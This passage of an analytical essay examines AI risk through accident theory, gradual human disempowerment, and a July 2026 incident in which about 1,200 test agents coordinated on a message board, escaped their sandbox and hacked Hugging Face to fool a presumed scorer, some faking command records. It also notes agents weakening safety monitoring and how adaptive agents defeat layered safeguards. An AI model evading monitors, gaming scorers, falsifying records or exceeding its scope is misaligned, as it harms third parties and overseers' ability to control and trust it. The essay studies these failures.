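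Researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts thought Perrow was too gloomy. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as American aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seemed to manage dangerous work with very few disasters. They credited this success to agreement that safety was a priority, constant learning from near misses, plenty of backup, and a culture in which junior staff could act on a problem themselves. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) concludes that people and AI systems doing high-risk work together must operate as a high-reliability organisation.

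Dulac and colleagues reply that these researchers chose easy cases. Air traffic control is safe because controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which makes the system loosely coupled. People in these organisations also know nearly everything technical about their work, which was never true of the shuttle and is not true of large language models. Dulac and colleagues also criticise Perrow for treating backup as the only engineering remedy, since designers can also remove a hazard or simplify the machine.

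The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This should have been a good case for high-reliability theory, since the armed forces had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, and no accidental nuclear war had occurred. But Sagan found near misses, including one in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring fault turned this into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving towards the runway flashing his lights.

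The incident fits Perrow's theory well, because a safety alarm interacted with an unknown wiring fault. A proponent of high-reliability theory could reply that the officer did stop the planes. The aftermath of such incidents is better evidence. If high-reliability theory were right, the armed forces should have learned from them, but Sagan found that they often didn't, partly because the organisations involved were protecting their own interests. Perrow reports that Sagan found high-reliability theory inadequate, though Perrow is not a neutral source, since the competing theory is his own.

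### The flash crash and the Post Office

Perrow suggested in 2001 that global financial markets might have become another risky system. On 6 May 2010, according to a joint report by two US regulators, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by how much other traders were trading, and ignored the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth. This raised trading volume, so the first program sold faster.

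The Dow Jones share index fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, then recovered most of the loss within the hour. Futures prices began to recover when the exchange's computers stopped trading for five seconds. Prosecutors later also blamed a London trader who had placed orders he meant to cancel. But the trading programs had largely done what their makers designed them to do, and a few seconds of slack helped to end the fall, as Perrow's theory would suggest.

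Between 1999 and 2015, the British Post Office prosecuted about 700 people, most of whom ran local branches, after its Horizon accounting software showed money missing. Errors in the software could produce these shortfalls. When branch owners complained, managers told them that nobody else was having trouble. The Post Office also denied that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, could alter branch accounts remotely, although they could. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, which the defendants had little chance of getting. Some went to prison. In 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash convictions in bulk.

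Vaughan's theory fits Horizon better than tight coupling does. The system was not tightly coupled, and managers had 16 years to stop the prosecutions, but each conviction seemed to confirm that the software worked and made the next complaint easier to dismiss. People trusted Horizon because they thought of it as a mere adding machine, so none of this depended on anyone regarding it as an agent.

### Lessons that AI developers have not learned

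Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply the study of disasters to AI. The title refers to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry, and to AUC, a common score for how well a model sorts cases into two classes. They argue that AI developers have failed to learn six lessons from earlier disasters: organisations underestimate risks, reward growth over safety, work in a permanent rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and leave operators to take the blame.

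One of their examples of suppressed bad news is Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk department ran a test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank collapsed.

The important lesson for the debate about misalignment is that safe parts don't guarantee a safe system. Kroll and colleagues rightly argue that testing or aligning a model can't establish that a hospital or an army using it will be safe. They also reject questions about risk "from AI", but that doesn't follow from their argument. Airlines test engines even though an aircraft with sound engines can still crash.

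One of the critics' own cases supports the alignment researchers they criticise. Developers trained a model to find the patients who most needed extra care, using the cost of past treatment as a stand-in for need. Less money is spent on Black patients in the United States than on white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated how ill Black patients were. The developers had worried about bias, but didn't see that their choice of stand-in would cause it. This is reward misspecification, the first problem on the alignment researchers' list. A better-run organisation might have noticed it sooner, but fixing it requires changing what the model learns to predict.

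### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world, a network fault grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went offline. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) states that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures.

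AI may have contributed indirectly to the NSA outage. AI tools had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, and organisations were hurrying to fix them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems had failed to come back up after this patching, including some at the NSA. The agency mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance, which could describe the same work. Former security officials quoted in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly makes such failures more likely.

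If Clayton is right, a safety measure caused the failure, as one did at the Fermi reactor. AI contributed by finding flaws faster than people could safely repair them. People debating the risk of rogue machines tend to overlook this kind of harm. Patching more slowly might not solve the problem, since attackers can use AI to find the same flaws. Organisations could test each patch on a spare copy of the system first, if they had spare copies and enough time.

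The outages are also mildly reassuring. Several large systems failed within a week, and the failures didn't combine into something worse. When many computers mishandled the new date in 2000, the failures also stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

### What would count against these theories

*Accidents, Normal* warns about hindsight. Investigators who find two suspicious conditions at the site of an accident tend to blame them without checking how many other plants had the same conditions and no accident. This is a problem for anyone who draws lessons from famous disasters, including Kroll and colleagues, because many companies that rush their work and dislike bad news never have a catastrophe.

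*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an argument by Matthijs Maas that AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are opaque, they interact quickly, and their developers are racing one another. If so, companies that connect many agents with no pauses for human checks should have more serious accidents than companies that run the same models separately. If they don't after some years, that would count against Perrow's theory. Researchers would have to rate complexity and coupling before any accidents happen, because they may be tempted to call any system complex once it has failed. Perrow cites one study, of the petroleum industry, that measured both and supported his theory.

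Barkett and colleagues argue that the conditions for normalised deviance are already present in AI companies. The companies write their own safety policies and carry out the tests those policies require, much as Boeing employees did a large part of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, which crashed twice and killed 346 people. But they admit that their evidence, such as the resignations of safety researchers, would also fit companies that were learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish the two, they propose looking at what prompts changes to a company's safety policy. They would expect a company that is learning to change its policy after new information about safety, and one that is normalising deviance to loosen it after its competitors' moves. Outsiders can check this now because the companies publish their revisions.

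High-reliability theory implies that companies where staff report near misses and can halt a release will have fewer serious accidents. It would be better to test this by counting accidents that outsiders would have noticed anyway than by counting reported incidents, since an honest company reports more of its incidents.

### Local disasters and global ones

Nearly all the disasters in this literature were local. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, and the US government later counted 17 releases in 20 years at American plants that could have been as bad. None was as bad, because the wind, the warnings or the number of people nearby were different. Perrow concluded that it is very hard to have a catastrophe, even with dangerous technology.

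The main exceptions are technologies whose effects can spread from one place to the rest of the world. Nuclear weapons are one example. Downer describes another, a common soil bacterium that a German company altered in the 1990s to turn farm waste into alcohol. Regulators' standard tests used sterile soil, but when researchers in Oregon tried the bacterium in living soil, their wheat plants died within two weeks. Scientists still dispute how much damage it could have done outside the laboratory. In a 2011 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Perrow concluded, with nuclear power in mind, that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist".

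A fault in software can spread very widely because so many people run identical copies. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, banks and hospitals. Technicians then repaired the computers, often one at a time, and the computers did nothing to prevent the repairs.

A fault of this kind would not be enough to cause a global AI catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that organisational failure could contribute to one by enabling other dangers, for example if weak permissions gave an AI system more access or a poor evaluation missed dangerous behaviour. On that account, accident theories help explain why people might fail to contain a misaligned system, but the system's own dispositions would still determine much of the damage. The theories are also less useful for explaining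 a gradual loss of control in which nothing breaks.

### Safeguards against something that looks for gaps

In the accidents Perrow describes, parts do not fail in order to cause a particular outcome. The valve at Three Mile Island stuck, but it would not have looked for another way to drain the reactor if an operator had blocked it. An AI agent that works around obstacles could look for another way, which changes how to calculate the protection that safeguards provide.

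Suppose an agent faces three safeguards, each of which fails in one situation out of 100. A random fault would get through all three about once in a million times. But an agent that could try 100 different approaches at each safeguard in turn would have a 63% chance of getting past each one, and about a 25% chance of getting past all three. Engineers who multiplied the failure rates as they would for a random fault would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 250,000.

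The agent would probably also fail dozens of times along the way. Staff at a high-reliability organisation would investigate the first few failed attempts. Staff who had seen many attempts fail might stop looking at them, as NASA's managers did with the O-rings. The same agent could therefore be fairly safe in one company and very dangerous in another.

Banks and armies have long designed safeguards against people who look for gaps, so engineers can start from those designs. Leveson's method, which Kroll and colleagues recommend for AI, also covers more than broken parts. It maps who or what controls each part of a system and what feedback the controllers get. But the method depends on accurate feedback. The light at Three Mile Island misled the operators because of how engineers had wired it. A coding agent, by contrast, may be able to edit the logs that its supervisors read, and two of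 OpenAI's agents have already weakened the company's safety monitoring. Engineers who use Leveson's method on such agents would have to include the agent among the things that can change the feedback, and keep at least one record that it can't reach.

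## How human control could be lost gradually through institutions and markets

Normal accidents begin when something breaks, but some researchers worry that people could also lose control of AI gradually, while everything works and no machine seizes power. Most of these researchers come from AI safety or philosophy, but they explain the risk through markets and governments, often in ways that resemble what Winner wrote about technological drift in 1977. On this subject, they overlap with their critics in science and technology studies more than the dispute between them suggests.

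### Structural and accumulative risk

Discussions of AI risk used to divide it into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, pointed out that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm. They added a third category, structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions.

Their example is the European railways before the First World War. Timetables interlocked so closely that a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent account this helped to turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the timetables mattered, but they could have had this effect without any train breaking down or anyone misusing one. Roughly, a risk is structural if it would have been about the same had any one person acted differently.

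Such pressures also affect how people build AI. Before the 2018 Uber crash, engineers switched off the emergency braking because they feared an over-sensitive car would look bad beside its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. An STS scholar could have written this analysis, but Dafoe directed a centre at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded.

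In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh tries to reconcile the two camps. She calls a risk decisive if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and accumulative if smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She imagines the year 2040, when fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. If she is right, the harms that critics such as Gebru study could lead to the kind of catastrophe Hinton fears.

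Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario includes feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the damage. Such slowing matters because harms accumulate only if they outpace repairs. If harms reduced a society's capacity to recover by 3% each year and nothing restored it, half would be gone after 23 years, but if people restored as much as they lost, it would not decline.

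### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could lose control without a collapse. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function, and that AI could remove that need.

Companies pay people because they need workers, and they make what those people want to buy. A company that replaces its workers with cheaper AI can undercut its competitors, which then have to replace their workers too. As this spreads, less of the economy's income goes to wages, and companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

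Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers mutinied after their officers ordered them to fire on crowds, and the tsar abdicated within days. A government with automated police and weapons would have less to fear from disobedience.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas used to spread only through people, so beliefs that ruined the people who held them tended to die out. AI systems can write, recommend and pass on material without human help, which weakens this check. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an otherwise sceptical essay, praises this argument.

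Each change can speed up the others. Companies that have grown rich by replacing workers can lobby for weaker labour laws, and AI-written media can make it seem sensible to let AI make more decisions. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough to prevent humans from losing control. They think the loss could be permanent and could even end in human extinction, because keeping people alive takes resources that could be used for other things.

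The weak point in the argument is its claim about how much of the good that institutions do depends on their needing people. Pensioners have mostly stopped working and don't fight in wars, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes count only while governments respect elections, which they do partly because workers and soldiers might otherwise rebel.

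### A government that lives on taxes from AI

Taxation is one example of how the process might work. Suppose wages make up a share *s* of national income and profits make up the rest. If the government taxes wages at rate *w* and profits at rate *p*, it collects *ws* + *p*(1 − *s*) as a share of national income. When *w* is higher than *p*, this share falls as *s* falls.

If *s* is 60%, *w* is 40% and *p* is 20%, the government collects 24% of national income from wages and 8% from profits, so workers supply three quarters of its revenue. If AI then reduces the wage share to 20%, revenue falls from 32% of national income to 24%. To make up the loss, the government has to raise the tax on profits to 30%, and three quarters of its revenue then comes from profits.

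A general strike would once have cut this government's revenue by at least three quarters while it lasted, but would now cut it by only a quarter, provided the machines kept running. Officials choosing between a new school and a power line for a data centre used to have a financial reason to build the school, because educated workers pay more tax. That reason is now much weaker, and a few AI companies can threaten to invest elsewhere.

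*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the early part of this shift using data from the European Union. In its main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in private business and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12%, but if public services keep up with demand, the deficit rises by nearly 1% of GDP. Almost all of the rise in the deficit comes from income shifting from wages to capital, which EU countries mostly tax less.

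If the government instead holds the real level of services fixed, the deficit shrinks by 1.5% of that value. Growth would also let it expand services by 7.3% without increasing the deficit, though people would want 11.3%. The model doesn't include politics, and wages rise in its main scenario, so it supports the claim about tax revenue but not the claim that governments would stop caring about their citizens.

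Defenders of the argument point to oil states. *Position* (2026) compares a future government that relies on AI taxes with "rentier states", which get most of their income from oil rather than from their citizens' work. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Their rulers could keep taxes low, buy support and pay for large security forces. But a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from before they had oil, and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic.

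Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive this kind of income. But Norway still needed its workers, so its example doesn't show what happens when most people's work loses its value.

The Gulf states also complicate the argument. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar are foreigners, and the economy could hardly run without them, but they can't vote, and they risk deportation if they strike. Qatari citizens, whose work matters much less to the economy, live comfortably. A government's need for people's labour evidently doesn't protect them unless they can safely withhold it. People whose labour isn't needed can also live well, though Qatar's citizens have little power to remove their rulers.

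Oil also lies within the country that taxes it, whereas the owners of AI may live elsewhere. In the model by Bastani and colleagues, foreign ownership of the new capital raises the deficit even if public services stay fixed, because income paid abroad escapes the consumption tax and possibly the tax on capital too. Many countries might therefore end up more like oil importers than like exporters such as Qatar.

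*Position* recommends taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. The tax could pay for a lot, but it would also make governments depend more on AI companies, so it matters who controls the money. Alaska, for example, has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could.

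### Whether the power goes to AI or to companies

Many STS scholars would accept much of this but deny that AI itself gains the power. O'Sullivan says that power goes to whoever controls the data centres, and his example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had no formal control over the board, but it was OpenAI's main funder and supplied its computing power. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman soon returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

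*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is more pessimistic about democratic control. It argues that large companies lawfully avoid tax on much of their profits while having more political influence than anyone else, and that modern democracies work this way by design. On this view, democratic oversight will do no better with AI companies. But the US government broke up Standard Oil in 1911 and AT&T in 1984, so democracies can evidently restrain large companies in some cases.

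The two accounts differ on whether the people at the top could change course if they wanted to. If they could, power has become concentrated among a few people. If anyone who tried would lose their position to a more ruthless rival, nobody is in control, however rich the winners are. The OpenAI crisis partly fits both accounts. The directors had formal authority but couldn't enforce it, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. However, Altman and Microsoft got the outcome they wanted, which suggests that some people were still in control.

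Most citizens might not notice the difference, but it matters for policy. Someone worried about corporate power would probably want to break up the largest AI companies. Doing so could make matters worse if the danger comes from competition, because twenty companies may find it harder than three to agree to keep people in charge. A government could address both problems by breaking up the companies and setting rules that all of them must follow.

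### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička, who draws on sociology and STS, calls accounts of gradual disempowerment technologically deterministic because they show society sliding towards disaster without resistance. People have often resisted in the past. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions.

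Jedlička also suggests that a "social singularity" could come before any technological one. He means an upheaval in which people, expecting superhuman AI, redirect or stop its development. This is a useful correction to forecasts that treat the public as passive. But he concedes that some paths may still end in disempowerment. Resistance can also fail, as the Luddites' did after the British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments could one day suppress such resistance without human soldiers, who might change sides.

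In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues offer a different reassurance, based on AI's dependence on human upkeep. They expect that automating this upkeep would take a long series of steps, and they describe each major step as a checkpoint where people could intervene. But people could lose control gradually through these same steps. Each step would make money for somebody, and a checkpoint is useless unless someone there has both the authority and a reason to stop. Governments could choose some checkpoints in advance, for example by requiring a public review if taxes on work fall below half of their revenue.

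*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a slow problem gives people time to study it and respond, with help from AI. That is true of many slow problems, but in this case people would be losing bargaining power while they waited for clearer evidence.

### Whether it requires misaligned AI

The essay's main objection is that even if nobody earns wages, people will still own the companies and computers, and AI can invest their money for them. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. The podcast host Rob Wiblin raised a similar point with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, saying that people who own the AI systems would still receive the income from them.

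This exposes a gap in some versions of the argument. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart that leads from job losses caused by AI to people being unable to afford basic necessities. Whether people would become that poor depends on who owns shares and what governments do with taxes. The richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, so the current distribution of shares would protect only a minority. Everyone else would depend on the government to share the proceeds, and even shareholders would need it to enforce their property rights.

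The essay accepts that extreme inequality is a real danger, but doubts that everyone, even presidents and the heads of AI companies, would lose control. If their AI systems were aligned, these people could ask them for honest advice, see what was coming and agree to prevent it. The essay offers a rough guess that everyone losing control despite having aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

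Defenders reply that competition can keep companies from following good advice. Suppose two companies of equal size use equally obedient AI. One has people review every important decision and grows by 5% a year, while the other drops the reviews and grows by 10%. The second company is twice as large as the first after 15 years and four times as large after 30. Most of the industry's decisions then go unreviewed, although no AI has disobeyed anyone. The second company's owners still collect the profits and could bring the reviews back, but they would lose their advantage. A law that made both companies review decisions would solve this, as long as foreign competitors had to do the same.

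The two sides also use the word "misaligned" differently. A chatbot designed to keep people talking may do what its developer intended even if its users end up lonelier. People who call this misalignment will find it in nearly every story of gradual disempowerment, while people who don't will conclude that a company can solve its alignment problem and still leave the public worse off.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the argument most distinctive when AI is mildly misaligned, so that it flatters users and plays down long-term dangers but doesn't seek power. The essay doubts that this would last, because people could put millions of very capable AI systems to work on alignment. But developers would have to train those systems on some measure of good research, and the essay acknowledges that the mild misalignment could persist if the systems learned to produce work that only looked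 good.

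## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach explained in two ways

Unlike gradual disempowerment, which is still a forecast, the break-in at Hugging Face has already happened. It left more than a thousand transcripts in which AI agents recorded their actions and reasoning. People have interpreted the break-in in opposite ways. Häggström, in *Going rogue*, called it the clearest warning shot so far. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, thought the main lesson was that self-serving hype leads regulators to the wrong fixes.

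### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a set of 898 puzzles called ExploitGym to measure how good its models were at hacking. Each puzzle gives an agent a known software flaw to exploit in order to retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions.

Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

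Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any puzzle. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they got the flag and fail them for cheating. The agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

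Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. An AI model classified the agents' motives, and the investigators had little time to check its work.

Wijk and colleagues' access was limited in other ways. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. They had agreed with the company to answer seven questions, none of which covered how the agents' behaviour arose in training, and they couldn't run the unreleased internal model behind most of the attack. The transcripts were so long that AI agents did most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the researchers can't rule out that it misled them.

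The basic numbers are fairly reliable. The investigators matched 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents whose transcripts they had, though a few of the matches were only likely. The findings about motives deserve more caution because they depend on an AI model's reading of what other AI models wrote.

### A machine off its leash

Salvaggio gives a sociotechnical explanation in *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an August essay on his website Cybernetic Forests. He writes that OpenAI turned off all of the models' safety mechanisms, gave them unsolvable puzzles and no way to quit, left a route to the internet open and didn't monitor them. Nobody told the agents to hack Hugging Face, but anyone who trains a system to find weaknesses should expect it to find some. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which Salvaggio cited in September, also blames human decisions.

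Salvaggio's figures are right. OpenAI's technical report says that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 puzzles, and that 93% of the puzzles discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved puzzle was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. The number of impossible puzzles is less clear. ExploitGym's creators say that 30 to 40% can't be solved in the intended way, which would be more than 198. OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag, so some of these puzzles may have counted as solved because models got the flag another way.

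His claim about safety mechanisms goes too far. OpenAI had left out the standing instructions, automatic reviewer and filters against hacking that its products have. But according to Wijk and colleagues, neither model was a version built to help with any request, and a few agents refused to join the attack.

The claim that nobody was monitoring is also not quite true. OpenAI wasn't running the monitor that reads its models' written reasoning, and it says the monitor's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But other alarms did work. On 27 June, one led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. This account is more damaging to OpenAI than Salvaggio's, and it supports his general point about human decisions.

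The missing safeguards can't explain how the behaviour began. Zvi, in *What Happened*, points out that models first created a message board during training, when they weren't being tested on hacking. OpenAI dates the first note to 12 May, when an agent that couldn't reach a protein database left a message asking others to upload the file it needed. The agent had no permitted way to get that file, so impossible tasks were already contributing to the problem.

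OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy it and got a high score. Over one training run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they weren't supposed to touch. Salvaggio can accept all this, because he regards training as another set of levers that engineers pull. But by July, the results of that training were in the model, and turning the filters back on would not have removed them.

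Salvaggio also objects to treating 1,200 agents as 1,200 different minds. About 95% of them were copies of the internal model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so many of them can make the same mistake. He calls such a group a "stochastic flock", after the description of language models as "stochastic parrots" that recombine text without understanding it. The idea helps explain why more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack soon after it took off, but it is less useful for explaining why a few refused.

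In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) goes further than Salvaggio and denies that the agents were cheating or hacking. He says that OpenAI hadn't restricted them properly and that they followed a logical path to an outside server. Those claims could both be true even if the agents were hacking. One agent wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

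### Whether "rogue AI" is a contradiction

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer 2026, written with Nobel Suhendra) makes a philosophical case against the agentic explanation. People who fear rogue AI imagine a generally intelligent system that follows a command so literally that it causes a disaster. Archer and Suhendra think this is a contradiction, because a generally intelligent agent would notice that the plan had become absurd and question it. In their view, language models can't do this and are instead "plot extenders", which continue whatever story the preceding text has started. They conclude that an AI that seems to go rogue is reaching the limits of its generality.

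Many of the agents wrote that the attack was out of scope, and some wondered whether it was ethical. Archer and Suhendra could reply that this was only more plot, since most of the doubters carried on anyway. But a few refused to take part. If refusing also just extends a plot, it is hard to see what an AI system could do that would count as stepping back from one.

Even if Archer and Suhendra are right about language models, their argument doesn't make the models safer. The argument from misaligned goals is about systems that are good at reaching an outcome and bad at recognising when they should stop. Breaking into Hugging Face took a lot of skill but evidently didn't require the kind of reflection that Archer and Suhendra have in mind, so such a system can harm a company whether or not it is "truly" general.

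### Persuasion, refusal and self-sacrifice

Before the investigation, Cotra had expected something much smaller. She assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had launched several others, and that they wanted to steal the answers. She thought reports of agents leaving each other notes might be garbled. She was surprised by the scale of the cooperation, the agents' willingness to risk their own tasks for one another, and their efforts to falsify the records of their work. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, though the ones the investigators found were small tests.

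Cotra concluded that, compared with the cheating people knew about six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. This conveys alarm vividly, but nobody has a scale for measuring that distance. Her surprise is more informative. She has worried about AI takeover for years, yet she misjudged both the size of the incident and the agents' motive, so the agentic framing had evidently not prepared her for either.

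Goedecke (2026) argues in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that we can predict AI agents better by treating them as human-like. He accepts that we could describe them as algorithms conditioned by their training. But he argues that we would then need a new theory for each thing the agents did together, whereas we would expect persuasion, refusal and self-sacrifice from something human-like.

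The transcripts contain examples of all three. One agent doubted that it should attack a real company's systems, until another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Some agents looked for others that were nearly out of computing budget and urged them to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks. One agent recruited this way tried to delay its experiment for two hours, but seems to have gone through with it after another agent told it to honour its commitment. During a break-in, an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent taking part in the break-in vetoed this as social engineering, and the agent that had asked obeyed.

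This is good evidence that words such as "persuade" and "refuse" are useful for describing the agents, but weaker evidence that anyone predicted their behavior. Goedecke says people who hold the human-like view arguably anticipated self-sacrificing AI agents in 2009, but the essay he links to is mainly about how a nation of rationalists could defend itself against barbarians.

The comparison with people also fails in places. Wijk and colleagues saw little free-riding, which is common in human groups. They searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, but none of them did. If 1,200 people each independently had even a 1% chance of reporting the attack, the chance that nobody reported it would be about one in 170,000. Copies of a model don't decide independently in this sense, so Salvaggio's comparison to a flock explains their silence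 better.

Some of the self-sacrifice was also less noble than it sounds. Many of the volunteers had already seen the flag for their own puzzle and thought they had little to lose, because they believed the scorer would fail them for it whatever they did next. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, which accounts for much of the cooperation on Goedecke's list.

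Goedecke's reply to Salvaggio about blame is more convincing. If overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, people could blame the company without proving that the interns were mindless. Likewise, calling the agents human-like doesn't excuse OpenAI.

### "Civilizations" and "rogue"

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel blamed the breach on three consecutive secret AI "civilizations". He and the neuroscientist Anil Seth take opposite sides in the debate over such language. Goedecke, whose view is closer to Patel's, thinks Seth gives reasonable grounds for doubting that computation can produce a conscious mind, but not for calling AI sentience "vanishingly unlikely".

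The word "civilization" partly fits what happened on the board. Agents left notes for their successors, and customs spread among them. One agent set up a personal mailbox that nobody used. A few hours later, another apparently had the same idea independently, and others copied it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures to prove their identity, and a later group picked up the practice. But "civilization" suggests a long history and a varied population, whereas these customs developed in under a week among copies of two models. Patel could be right about the customs and Seth about consciousness, since an agent can copy a useful habit without feeling anything.

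The word "rogue" causes similar trouble. In July, Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* quoted Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, as saying that the system did what OpenAI asked, though by cheating, and so had not gone rogue. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, called it rogue in the sense that it did something clearly unintended, but did not say it had malicious goals of its own. Hobbhahn's description fits the later findings better, because the instructions told each agent to use only the flaw named in its puzzle, and an agent that hacked another company was not doing what OpenAI had asked.

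### A false belief and a standing instruction

Salvaggio's explanation has difficulty accounting for what the agents believed about the scorer. He says they had a task with no answer, but they had found a way to get the answers days before they broke into Hugging Face. They kept going because they believed the scorer ran a check that didn't exist. Someone who knew everything about OpenAI's test, but not what the agents had concluded from the paper, would have expected them to hand in their flags and stop. To explain the attack, Salvaggio would have to include this false belief, or say that reading the paper led the models to produce text about a strict scorer and then act on it. The second version gives the same explanation without the word "belief". Salvaggio can hardly dismiss what the agents wrote as irrelevant, since he holds that a model's language is its reasoning.

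The agentic explanation can't account for why this happened in these tests and not in millions of ordinary conversations. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI has a commercial interest in reassuring customers with this result, but a sociotechnical explanation would also predict it. A hundredfold reduction would have left seven attackers instead of 700, and they might never have found one another.

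The same result is also evidence about the model. The standing instructions in OpenAI's coding product, which had a similar effect in early experiments, encourage agents to stay within bounds, and they would make little difference to a system that had no tendency to go out of bounds.

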